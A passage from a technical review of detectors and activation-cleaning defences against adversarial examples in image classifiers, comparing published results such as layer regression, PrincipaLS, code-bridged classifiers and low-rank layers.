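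The adaptive attack limited the change to each pixel, and the main model had been trained against attacks with that kind of limit. The Carlini-Wagner attack instead limits the Euclidean length of the change, and the detector provided nearly all of the protection against it. An adaptive version of the Carlini-Wagner attack would test the detector harder, but Zizzo and colleagues did not try one.

### Changes from one layer to the next

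Other detectors track an image's activations through several layers. *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations Through Spatial Behavior in Activation Spaces* (2018) relies on how activation values change from layer to layer and reports that this adds little computation. *NIC* (2019), by Ma and colleagues, attaches dense classifiers to successive layers of the frozen main model and learns from normal images how the classifiers' predictions usually change between neighbouring layers. A digit classified as a 4 until the last few layers and then as a 9 could stand out, even if its final activations are typical of a 9.

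These designs depend on attacks detectably changing the activations of some layer, but researchers disagree about which layers show the change most clearly. Zizzo and colleagues found that encoders on deeper layers added less, and explained that a misclassified image's activations look more like those of the wrong class in deeper layers. *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders* (2020) trained a separate autoencoder on each chosen layer and found the deepest layers the most informative.

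The two findings may be compatible because the detectors measure different things. A neighbour count depends on disagreement about the class, which disappears once the activations match the wrong class. An autoencoder detector measures the error in rebuilding the activations, which can persist after the class has changed. The main models also differ, since Zizzo and colleagues used robust ones.

Sperl and colleagues' *DLA* (2019) uses a second network to analyse the main model's dense layers. It did poorly against an adaptive attack on CIFAR-10, according to results that *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) presents alongside its own. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, DLA withstood 62.6% of attacks that changed each pixel by at most 0.01, but none of those that changed pixels by up to 8/255, about 0.03. Even when it rejected half of all normal images, it withstood only 28.2%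 of the stronger attacks.

### Predicting one layer from another

Two recent detectors use small dense networks to test whether a model's layers are consistent with one another. *Universal and Efficient Detection of Adversarial Data* (Mumcu and Yilmaz, 2025) presents a method called layer regression. A dense network with two hidden layers predicts the activations in the second-to-last layer from parts of three earlier layers. The detector flags an image if the prediction's mean squared error is too large.

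The method relies on an attack changing early activations only slightly but late ones by much more. Suppose a normal image has an early activation of 1.0 and a late one of 2.0, and the dense network predicts 2.1 for the late one, giving a squared error of 0.01. An attack shifts the early activation only to 1.05 but the late one to −3. Because the dense network responds smoothly to small changes, it now predicts 2.2, and the squared error rises to about 27.

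The detector works only because the dense network is an imperfect substitute for the layers it skips. A perfect substitute would amplify the attack in the same way and predict −3, so the prediction error would be zero. The dense network must therefore be accurate on normal images without sharing the main model's sensitivity to attacks.

This affects which layers to use. Mumcu and Yilmaz compared four choices on CIFAR-100 with DeiT, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The table gives the AUC for projected gradient descent and for PIF, an attack that spreads its changes over patches of pixels.

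| Layers used for the prediction | Projected gradient descent | PIF |
|---|---:|---:|
| First attention layer | 0.697 | 0.744 |
| Fifth, sixth and seventh | 0.867 | 0.972 |
| Eighth, thirteenth and seventeenth | 0.751 | 0.746 |
| Last attention layer | 0.567 | 0.521 |

The late activations are hard to predict from the first layer, even for normal images. By the last layer, the attack has already changed the input to the prediction, so little inconsistency remains. Mumcu and Yilmaz trained the dense network only on normal images, but they used two attacks to choose its inputs. Both also appear in the main tests, so those results may be somewhat optimistic.

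The average AUC across seven attacks and six main models was 0.99 on ImageNet and 0.97 on CIFAR-100. The lowest score was 0.85. The method also worked outside image classification, with average AUCs of 0.93 on video and 0.99 on speech.

Layer regression took 0.0004 seconds per image on a desktop GPU. EPS-AD, a detector that uses a large image-generating model and was about as accurate on ImageNet, took 3.0 seconds. Mumcu and Yilmaz say layer regression is 1.3 million times faster, but by these timings it is about 7,500 times faster.

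Their adaptive attack raises the main model's loss while lowering the prediction error. To counter it, they shuffle the detector's inputs for each image. The AUC fell to between 0.78 and 0.81 on ViT, another vision transformer.

The experiments suggest that a better attack would do more damage. The AUC was 0.81 whether the attack could change each pixel by up to 4 or up to 128 out of 255. An attacker with the larger limit can use every image available under the smaller one and many more, so a strong attack should succeed more often. Mumcu and Yilmaz also tried only one balance between fooling the main model and evading the detector.

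Yun and colleagues make the prediction in the opposite direction. Small dense networks use the last hidden layer to rebuild earlier ones, and the detector examines the size of the errors and how unevenly they are spread. With errors $e_1, \dots, e_n$ in $n$ layers, the score is

$$\big(\log n - H\big)\,\log\!\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_k e_k\Big),$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the errors after a softmax, a measure that is highest when they are all equal. Errors of 1, 1, 1 and 5 give a score of 0.78. Four errors of 5 give a score of 0, because the first factor vanishes. An attack could therefore avoid a high score by spreading its effects evenly, even if every layer were hard to rebuild.

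The design assumes that attacks rarely do this. To test the assumption, Yun and colleagues compared clean images with altered versions in 12 combinations of dataset and main model, and measured how much the difference grew at each layer. The growth exceeded the normal range in at least one layer for 87.5% of attacked images, compared with 3.6% of images with harmless changes such as cropping or random noise. On average, a single layer accounted for 70% of the total growth in attacked images.

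A second score measures how much a few slight transformations of the image change the main model's output, relative to how much they change its activations. The detector puts both scores on a common scale and adds their squares. On ImageNet, the combined score's AUC was 0.976 for the fast gradient sign method, above 0.99 for projected gradient descent and 0.912 for the Carlini-Wagner attack.

The "small networks" save fewer resources than that description suggests. The detector for the CIFAR-10 model has 2.59 million parameters, 1.49 times as many as the main model, so it needs more memory than a copy of the main model would. Computing the second score also requires running the main model again on the transformed images.

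Yun and colleagues set the threshold using normal images held out from training. To reject a share $\alpha$ of normal images, they sort the scores of $n$ held-out images and use the score in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ as the threshold. With 5,000 images and a target of 5%, the false-alarm rate on new images was 5.58%. DeepFense's false-alarm rates were further from their targets. The false-alarm rate can rise sharply if the kind of image changes, and the operator then has to set the threshold again.

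In the hardest adaptive test, the attacker minimised the combined detection score while trying to change the label. The defence withstood only 21% to 23% of these attacks on CIFAR-10, at a false-alarm rate of 5% and with each pixel changed by at most 8/255. Yun and colleagues tried three weights for evading the detector, and the defence did worst at the largest, so a still larger weight might have produced a stronger attack.

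With an adversarially trained main model, the figure rose to over 93%. Robust training probably accounts for much of this, since it also helped two older detectors. At a false-alarm rate of 25%, they withstood about 19% of attacks with an ordinary main model, but 75% and 93% with the robust one.

### Singular value decomposition in the Bologna detector

Rezaei (2026), in *Statistical Characterization of Deep Neural Network Intermediate Activations for Adversarial Attacks Detection*, a master's thesis at the University of Bologna, returns to the weak directions that Li and Li had rejected. It finds them from the layer's weights instead of from normal images. Singular value decomposition writes a weight matrix as

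$$W = U\Sigma V^\top,$$

where the columns $v_i$ of $V$ are directions in the layer's input and the singular values $\sigma_i$ on the diagonal of $\Sigma$ are their stretching factors. An activation vector $a$ has the coordinates $\alpha_i = v_i^\top a$. The detector adds up the squares of the last 100 coordinates it keeps, which belong to the weakest of those directions, and flags the image if this "tail energy" is too high.

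These directions differ from the minor components of PCA. Normal images may vary a lot along a direction that the layer's weights hardly use, and PCA would then rank that direction highly.

Rezaei tested the idea on CIFAR-100 with two wide residual networks, which are ResNets with many filters per layer. The attacks were the four that make up AutoAttack. APGD-CE and APGD-T are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step sizes. FAB-T searches for the smallest change that crosses a class boundary, and Square alters square regions of the image without using gradients. The table gives the AUC for the 28-layer network.

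| Layer | APGD-CE | APGD-T | FAB-T | Square |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.566 | 0.592 | 0.501 | 0.628 |
| 6 | 0.838 | 0.949 | 0.520 | 0.533 |
| 7 | 0.887 | 0.961 | 0.535 | 0.553 |
| 28 | 1.000 | 0.430 | 0.311 | 0.277 |

In the middle layers, tail energy detects the two gradient attacks well but is close to chance on FAB-T and Square, so Rezaei designed the final detector for the gradient attacks only. In the last layer, it separates APGD-CE images from normal ones perfectly, but its scores for the other attacks are below 0.5, so those images tend to have less tail energy than normal ones. A detector that also flagged unusually low values might catch more of them.

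A detector that treated both low confidence in the main model and high tail energy as signs of an attack might catch attacks that either measure alone would miss. APGD-CE produces wrong answers with almost complete confidence, but the other three attacks usually leave the ordinary main models less confident than they are on normal images.

The method also failed on an adversarially trained network, where the tail energies of normal and adversarial images overlapped strongly. Unlike Deep Latent Defence, it cannot simply be added to a robust main model.

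These results do not cover an attacker who knows about the detector, and such an attacker may have an easy task. The layer's output, leaving out its constant term, is

$$Wa = \sum_i \sigma_i\,\alpha_i\,u_i,$$

where $u_i$ are the columns of $U$. If a weak direction has a singular value of 0.1, a coordinate of 2 adds 4 to the tail energy but only 0.2 to the length of the output. Removing that coordinate would hide the evidence and barely affect the next layer. Li and Li gave up their 99% accurate classifier for the same reason, although an attacker here would still have to find pixel changes that produce the desired activations.

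### Comparison of the designs

The results below come from different main models, datasets and attack limits, so they do not rank the detectors.

| Detector | What it computes | Trained on attacks | Attacks that ignore the detector | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Li | PCA and other statistics of convolutional layers, with linear classifiers | Yes | AUC 0.907 on ImageNet; first stage caught 56% at 40% false alarms in a CIFAR-10 retest | Not tested |
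| Metzen and colleagues | Small network on an inner layer | Yes | 81% caught at 28% false alarms in a CIFAR-10 retest | Defeated, with changes 34% larger |
| Feinman and colleagues | Density of the predicted class in the last hidden layer | No | Effective on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Defeated on MNIST, with changes 86% larger |
| Zizzo and colleagues | Encoders and nearest neighbours, with a robust main model | Yes | AUC 0.99 on MNIST and 0.91 on SVHN | AUC 0.98 on MNIST and 0.81 on SVHN |
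| Mumcu and Yilmaz | Prediction of a late layer from earlier ones | No | Average AUC 0.99 on ImageNet and 0.97 on CIFAR-100 | AUC about 0.80 on one model |
| Yun and colleagues | Reconstruction of earlier layers, and stability of the output | No | AUC 0.91 to above 0.99 on ImageNet | 21% to 23% withstood on CIFAR-10 at 5% false alarms |
| Rezaei | Energy in the weak directions of a layer's weights | No | AUC 0.89 to 0.96 for gradient attacks on CIFAR-100 and about 0.54 for the others, at layer 7 | Attacks targeted only the main model |

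## Projections that clean the representation inside the main model

A defence can also use a projection to repair the main model's activations instead of judging them. It replaces each activation vector with its closest match among those typical of normal images, and the main model carries on from there. If $\mu$ is the mean of normal activations and the columns of $W$ are their leading principal components, the replacement for $x$ is

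$$\hat{x} = \mu + WW^\top(x - \mu).$$

Two dense layers can do this, one to compress the vector and one to expand it again.

The projection deletes everything outside the retained subspace. This can destroy the evidence a detector needs, but it is the purpose of a cleaner, because the deleted part of the attack never reaches the later layers. A change inside the subspace passes through unaltered, without any warning to the user.

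A cleaning projection rejects no images, so it raises no false alarms, but it alters the representation of every image, including normal ones. This lowers accuracy, and users get wrong answers where a detector would have given no answer.

### PrincipaLS in a novelty detector

*Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* (Lo, Oza and Patel, 2021) introduces a cleaning method called PrincipaLS ("principal latent space"). It protects novelty detectors, which learn from a single class and flag everything else. The detector is an autoencoder. If it is trained only on images of the digit 8, for example, it reconstructs 8s well and 3s badly, so the reconstruction error can serve as a novelty score. An attacker tries to raise the error for 8s and lower it for other digits.

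PrincipaLS sits between the encoder and the decoder. The encoder outputs a grid of positions, each with one number per channel (the output of one filter). If the number of channels doubles at each layer, as the description suggests, the grid has 16 positions with 512 channels each, or 8,192 numbers.

1. A PCA across channels describes the 512 numbers at each position by one coordinate along a single learned direction. This leaves 16 numbers.
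2. A PCA across positions treats those 16 numbers as one vector and keeps eight coordinates.
3. The module reverses both steps to restore the original size, and the decoder rebuilds the image from the result.

The attacker can therefore influence only eight numbers. During training, the module moves its stored components slightly towards those of each new batch, so that they stay up to date as the network changes. The components stay fixed after training.

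The table gives the AUC for telling the known class from the others, averaged over ten choices of known class. Fashion-MNIST contains greyscale pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST. The version with PrincipaLS also uses adversarial training.

| Dataset and images | No defence | Adversarial training | PrincipaLS |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST, unaltered | 0.964 | 0.961 | 0.973 |
| MNIST, projected gradient descent | 0.051 | 0.357 | 0.706 |
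| Fashion-MNIST, unaltered | 0.892 | 0.890 | 0.909 |
| Fashion-MNIST, projected gradient descent | 0.088 | 0.368 | 0.613 |
| CIFAR-10, unaltered | 0.550 | 0.546 | 0.577 |
| CIFAR-10, projected gradient descent | 0.034 | 0.145 | 0.246 |

The AUC can fall below 0.5 because the attacker alters both kinds of image until the detector ranks most pairs in the wrong order. On CIFAR-10, the detector is barely better than guessing even on unaltered images, so the useful evidence comes from the two greyscale datasets.

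The gain depends on how severe the reduction is. When Lo and colleagues kept 64 channel directions instead of one, the AUC under attack on MNIST fell from 0.706 to 0.557, while the AUC on unaltered digits hardly changed. Reducing the positions to a single coordinate was too severe and gave an AUC of 0.549. The module slowed the detector by 13.3%, from 18,000 to 15,600 images a second.

PrincipaLS is differentiable, so an ordinary gradient attack with access to the weights already computes gradients through it. Lo and colleagues also tried two attacks designed around the projection. One made the activations before and after the projection as similar as possible, so that the module would have nothing to remove. The other pushed the projected activations away from those of the unaltered image. Neither did more damage than the ordinary attack, but each added a second goal that competed with the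 first, so these results are only weak evidence that no stronger attack exists.

### One class or ten

Lo and colleagues argue that this much compression is acceptable for novelty detection but not for classification. A detector for 8s has to preserve only what 8s have in common. If the projection makes the representation of a 3 resemble that of an 8, the decoder outputs an 8 and the reconstruction error for the 3 rises, as it should. This would explain why PrincipaLS also helped on unaltered images. A classifier needs the differences between classes, which the same projection may erase.

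To test this, they put the module between the last convolutional layer and the final dense layer of a ResNet-18. The attack changed each pixel by up to 8/255.

| CIFAR-10 classifier | Accuracy, normal images | Accuracy, projected gradient descent |
|---|---:|---:|
| No defence | 94.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training alone | 83.3% | 51.2% |
| PrincipaLS, 1 channel direction | 36.0% | 30.6% |
| PrincipaLS, 8 channel directions | 71.1% | 47.0% |
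| PrincipaLS, 64 channel directions | 72.7% | 48.3% |

The module clearly harms this classifier, but the reason is less certain. The drop in accuracy with one direction is easy to explain if the network averages over positions after the module, as a ResNet normally does, because the final layer then has to tell ten classes apart from a single number. With 64 directions the module can keep far more information, yet accuracy on normal images is still 10.6 points below that of adversarial training alone.

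Ten classes do not need that many directions, since nine were enough for Kamoi and Kobayashi's CIFAR-10 classifier. PrincipaLS also compresses the positions and uses a sigmoid to map the activations to between 0 and 1, and either change could account for some of the loss. Adversarial training may also spread class information over more directions.

Lo and colleagues also trained a novelty detector with two known classes, the digits 0 and 2. Under attack, its AUC was 0.412 with PrincipaLS and 0.052 with adversarial training alone. The 0.412 is below the 0.706 average for single digits, which is consistent with the idea that tolerance shrinks as classes are added, but one pair of digits is weak evidence.

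### An autoencoder in the middle of a classifier

Echeberria-Barrio, Gil-Lerchundi and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Deep Learning defenses Against Adversarial Examples Through Visualizations*, cleaned activations with an autoencoder instead of PCA. Their classifier sorts breast-tissue images into cancer and non-cancer, using the convolutional layers of VGG16 followed by dense layers. They trained the autoencoder to rebuild the activations between the convolutional and dense layers and inserted it there, without retraining the classifier. This adds one small network's computation to each prediction.

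The defence reduced accuracy on normal images from 85.1% to 82.4%, and the defended classifier resisted 60.4% of the adversarial examples that had fooled the original. An autoencoder that cleaned the image itself resisted 70.5%, but reduced accuracy on normal images to 70.0%. Cleaning inside the network therefore preserved more of the information the dense layers needed.

The small loss only slightly contradicts Lo and colleagues, because this task has only two classes. Having two classes also makes recovery easier, because if the cleaning step changes a wrong label, the new label must be right.

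The 60.4% figure applies to attacks prepared before the defence existed. Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues could still produce new adversarial examples against the defended model, although some of the changes became visible to people.

### Classifying from the compressed code

When an autoencoder sits in front of a classifier, its decoder turns the compressed code back into an image, and the classifier's first layers then extract features from that image again. *Code-Bridged Classifier (CBC)* (Behnia, Mirzaeian and colleagues, 2020) reduces this redundancy by removing the decoder and several of those early layers.

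One defence first trains a denoising autoencoder, which learns to rebuild clean images from noisy ones. It then freezes the encoder and trains a shorter classifier directly on the encoder's output. This avoids the decoder's reconstruction errors, which can push a normal image across a class boundary.

| CIFAR-10 model | Multiply-accumulate operations per image | Running time for the evaluation set |
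|---|---:|---:|
| Original classifier | 0.59 billion | 1,673 s |
| Autoencoder and classifier | 0.63 billion | 1,750 s |
| Code-Bridged Classifier | 0.19 billion | 1,192 s |

The Code-Bridged Classifier needs 68% less computation than the undefended classifier, but its running time is only 29% shorter. The undefended classifier had an accuracy of about 90% on normal images and 0% to 20% under attack. In Behnia and colleagues' charts, the Code-Bridged Classifier does better than a classifier preceded by a full autoencoder, on both normal and adversarial images. They recommend it against attackers who do not know the model, and acknowledge that attackers with full knowledge are very hard to stop.

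In *Mitigating Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks via Denoising and Compression*, Mahfuz, Sahay and El Gamal (2021) tested such attackers on a nearly identical design, the "hidden layer defense". They trained its encoder on adversarial images, and it reduced each CIFAR-10 image from 3,072 numbers to 768. They report that their defences cut the classifier's training time by up to 42%. The table shows the classifier's accuracy.

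| Attack on CIFAR-10 | No defence | Defended, attack ignores the defence | Defended, attack targets the defence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 90.4% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Projected gradient descent | 39.5% | 82.2% | 55.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 6.3% | 82.8% | 9.8% |
| DeepFool | 6.3% | 82.7% | 9.6% |

Nearly all the protection against the last two attacks disappears once the attacker includes the encoder. Neither attack has a fixed limit on the size of the change, so these figures show that adversarial images exist but don't measure how large the changes are. Projected gradient descent limited the Euclidean length of the change to 0.25, and the defence still gained 16 points against an informed attacker, though it lost seven points on normal images.

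Mahfuz and colleagues propose choosing at random among several defences, including no defence. The undefended classifier was still 90.1% accurate on Carlini-Wagner images made to fool the hidden layer defence. But the attack makes the smallest change that fools its target, so there is little reason to expect its images to fool other versions of the classifier. A stronger change might fool several versions, and an attacker who can try again gets a new random choice each time.

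### Low-rank layers

A low-rank layer builds the projection into the classifier. Schotthöfer, Yang and Schnake (2025), in *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks*, write the weight matrix as

$$W = USV^\top,$$

where $V^\top$ reduces the input to $r$ coordinates, the small matrix $S$ mixes them, and $U$ expands the result. Unlike PCA, training chooses the directions to suit the classification task. For $n$ inputs and outputs, the layer needs $2nr + r^2$ multiplications instead of $n^2$. With $n = 512$ and $r = 32$, that is 33,792 instead of 262,144.

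Low-rank compression alone made a VGG16 network less robust. Against a one-step gradient attack with a perturbation of Euclidean length 0.3, the full network was 54.96% accurate and the compressed version 43.39%. Schotthöfer and colleagues attribute this to the compressed network stretching some directions more than others. In one layer, the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value, which measures this unevenness, rose from 1.97 to 3.38.

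They therefore add a penalty during training that pushes all the singular values of $S$ towards the same size:

$$\mathcal{R}(S) = \|S^\top S - \alpha^2 I\|, \qquad \alpha^2 = \tfrac{1}{r}\|S\|^2 .$$

Singular values of 3 and 1 give a penalty of 5.7, and two equal values give 0. On the UCM dataset, the penalty raised the accuracy of a VGG16 with layers compressed by about 95% from 72.4% to 78.7% against a one-step attack of length 0.1, and from 93.9% to 94.6% on normal images. Schotthöfer and colleagues report that such networks can match or exceed the robustness of uncompressed ones. The penalty corrects for unequal singular values in $S$, a problem that a plain PCA projection doesn't have because it stretches all its retained directions equally.

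Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations*, instead pushed the activations themselves into a low-dimensional subspace. During training, a side branch tries to reproduce each activation vector $a$ through a low-rank matrix $M$, with the loss

$$\|M^\top(a + b) - (a + b)\|^2,$$

where $b$ is a learned shift. The classifier has to produce activations that survive the projection. A further term keeps their length near 1, since otherwise the network could reduce the loss by shrinking them. The branch disappears after training, so predictions cost nothing extra.

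A real low-rank dense layer in the same place did not help, and was sometimes worse than no defence. Sanyal and colleagues explain that its untrained weights block useful gradients early in training. Projecting the activations of an already trained network did not make it robust either.

The side branch kept accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images at about 95%. The next table shows accuracy under projected gradient descent with 20 steps. The transferred attacks used images made for an ordinary network.

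| Network and attack | Change up to 8/255 | Change up to 20/255 |
|---|---:|---:|
| ResNet-18, ordinary, direct | 26.7% | 2.3% |
| ResNet-18, two side branches, direct | 37.6% | 23.6% |
| ResNet-18, two side branches, transferred | 62.5% | 25.8% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary, direct | 31.0% | 4.5% |
| ResNet-50, one side branch, direct | 78.5% | 76.6% |
| ResNet-50, one side branch, transferred | 56.8% | 20.6% |

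The ResNet-50 results cannot show real robustness. An attacker with the weights could use the transferred images, so true accuracy under attack is at most 56.8% and 20.6%. The direct attack probably failed because the network's gradients were misleading. The ResNet-18 results are more consistent, but that attack was also weak. At 8/255, it left an undefended network with 26.7% accuracy, while the attack used by Lo and colleagues reduced an undefended network's accuracy to zero.

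The experiments are better evidence that classifiers can tolerate compression if they are trained for it. On CIFAR-100, a simple classifier using the low-rank network's activations was 78.1% accurate with all 2,048 activations and 76.5% accurate with ten principal components. The same reduction lowered accuracy from 75.6% to 68.4% for the ordinary network. The claim that classification needs a large representation is therefore too strong, but preserving accuracy on normal images does not make a classifier robust to adversarial examples.

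### The dispute over PCA and adversarial training

Three studies reached conflicting results on whether PCA makes classifiers more robust. All three apply PCA to the input image rather than to a hidden layer, so they provide only indirect evidence about cleaning activations.

Al-Najjar and Megyeri (2022), in *PCA improves the adversarial robustness of neural networks*, found that PCA improved robustness both with and without adversarial training. Rao, Lakshminarayanan and Rajkumar (2025), in *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability*, found that PCA conflicts with adversarial training and lowers accuracy on both normal and attacked images. Steunou and colleagues found that sparse PCA, whose components each use only a few pixels, was more robust than ordinary PCA.

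| | Al-Najjar and Megyeri | Rao and colleagues | Steunou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dense network, up to four hidden layers | Network with linear layers that switch units on and off | Dense network, two hidden layers |
| Data | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | MNIST; grey aeroplanes and frogs from CIFAR-10 |
| Comparison | Learned or random projection of the same size | Different amounts of PCA reduction | Sparse against ordinary PCA |
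| Adversarial training | Up to 0.1 per pixel, 10 steps | Up to 0.3 per pixel, 40 steps | None |
| Main test | Up to 0.1 per pixel, 100 steps and 10 restarts; also two other distances | Up to 0.3 per pixel, 40 steps | Up to 0.2, several attacks |

The results of the first two studies are closer than their conclusions suggest. After adversarial training, Al-Najjar and Megyeri found gains from PCA only when they limited the Euclidean length of the change or the sum of its pixel values. When they limited the change to each pixel, as Rao and colleagues did, PCA only matched the learned projection. It is still unclear why, with this limit, one study found no effect and the other found a loss.

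One possible explanation is the size of the attack. A change of 0.3 per pixel can move an image three times as far along the leading components as a change of 0.1, and PCA removes none of that movement. Rao and colleagues' dense model also performed poorly before they added PCA. Adversarial training had cut its accuracy on normal MNIST digits from 97.7% to 66.4%, whereas a convolutional version kept 97.5%. Any loss of information might hurt a model that was already this weak, even though they widened its layers to compensate.

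The comparisons differ too. MNIST pixels are mostly black or white, so a network could resist small changes by rounding each pixel. PCA makes this harder by mixing the pixels before any non-linear step. Al-Najjar and Megyeri's alternative also begins with a linear projection, so it has the same problem, and their test would not reveal the lost robustness.

Rao and colleagues offer a geometric reason, which is that PCA finds planes close to the data, while adversarial training moves the planes that switch units on and off further away from the data. But a network could use both kinds of plane, because the PCA planes describe where the data lie and the switching planes divide the data.

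Steunou and colleagues' result does not settle the dispute, because they used no adversarial training and compared only two kinds of PCA. Under the fast gradient sign method at 0.1 per pixel on MNIST, the classifier with ordinary PCA fell below 80% accuracy and the sparse one stayed above 95%. They also prove that a two-class linear classifier with weights $u$ after a projection $P$ keeps its answer if every pixel changes by less than

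$$\frac{m}{\|P^\top u\|_1},$$

where $m$ is its margin, the score by which the correct class wins. Sparse components tend to shrink the denominator. For changes of limited Euclidean length, the denominator is $\|P^\top u\|_2$, and sparsity offers no such general advantage. Ordinary PCA never makes this larger than the length of $u$, while sparse components of length 1 can do so if they are not at right angles. On MNIST, the two methods indeed performed similarly against small changes of this kind.

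Lo and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test is more relevant to cleaning activations because it combined adversarial training with a projection in a hidden layer. The combination's best accuracy under attack was 2.9 points lower than that of adversarial training alone, which is closer to Rao and colleagues' finding than to an improvement.
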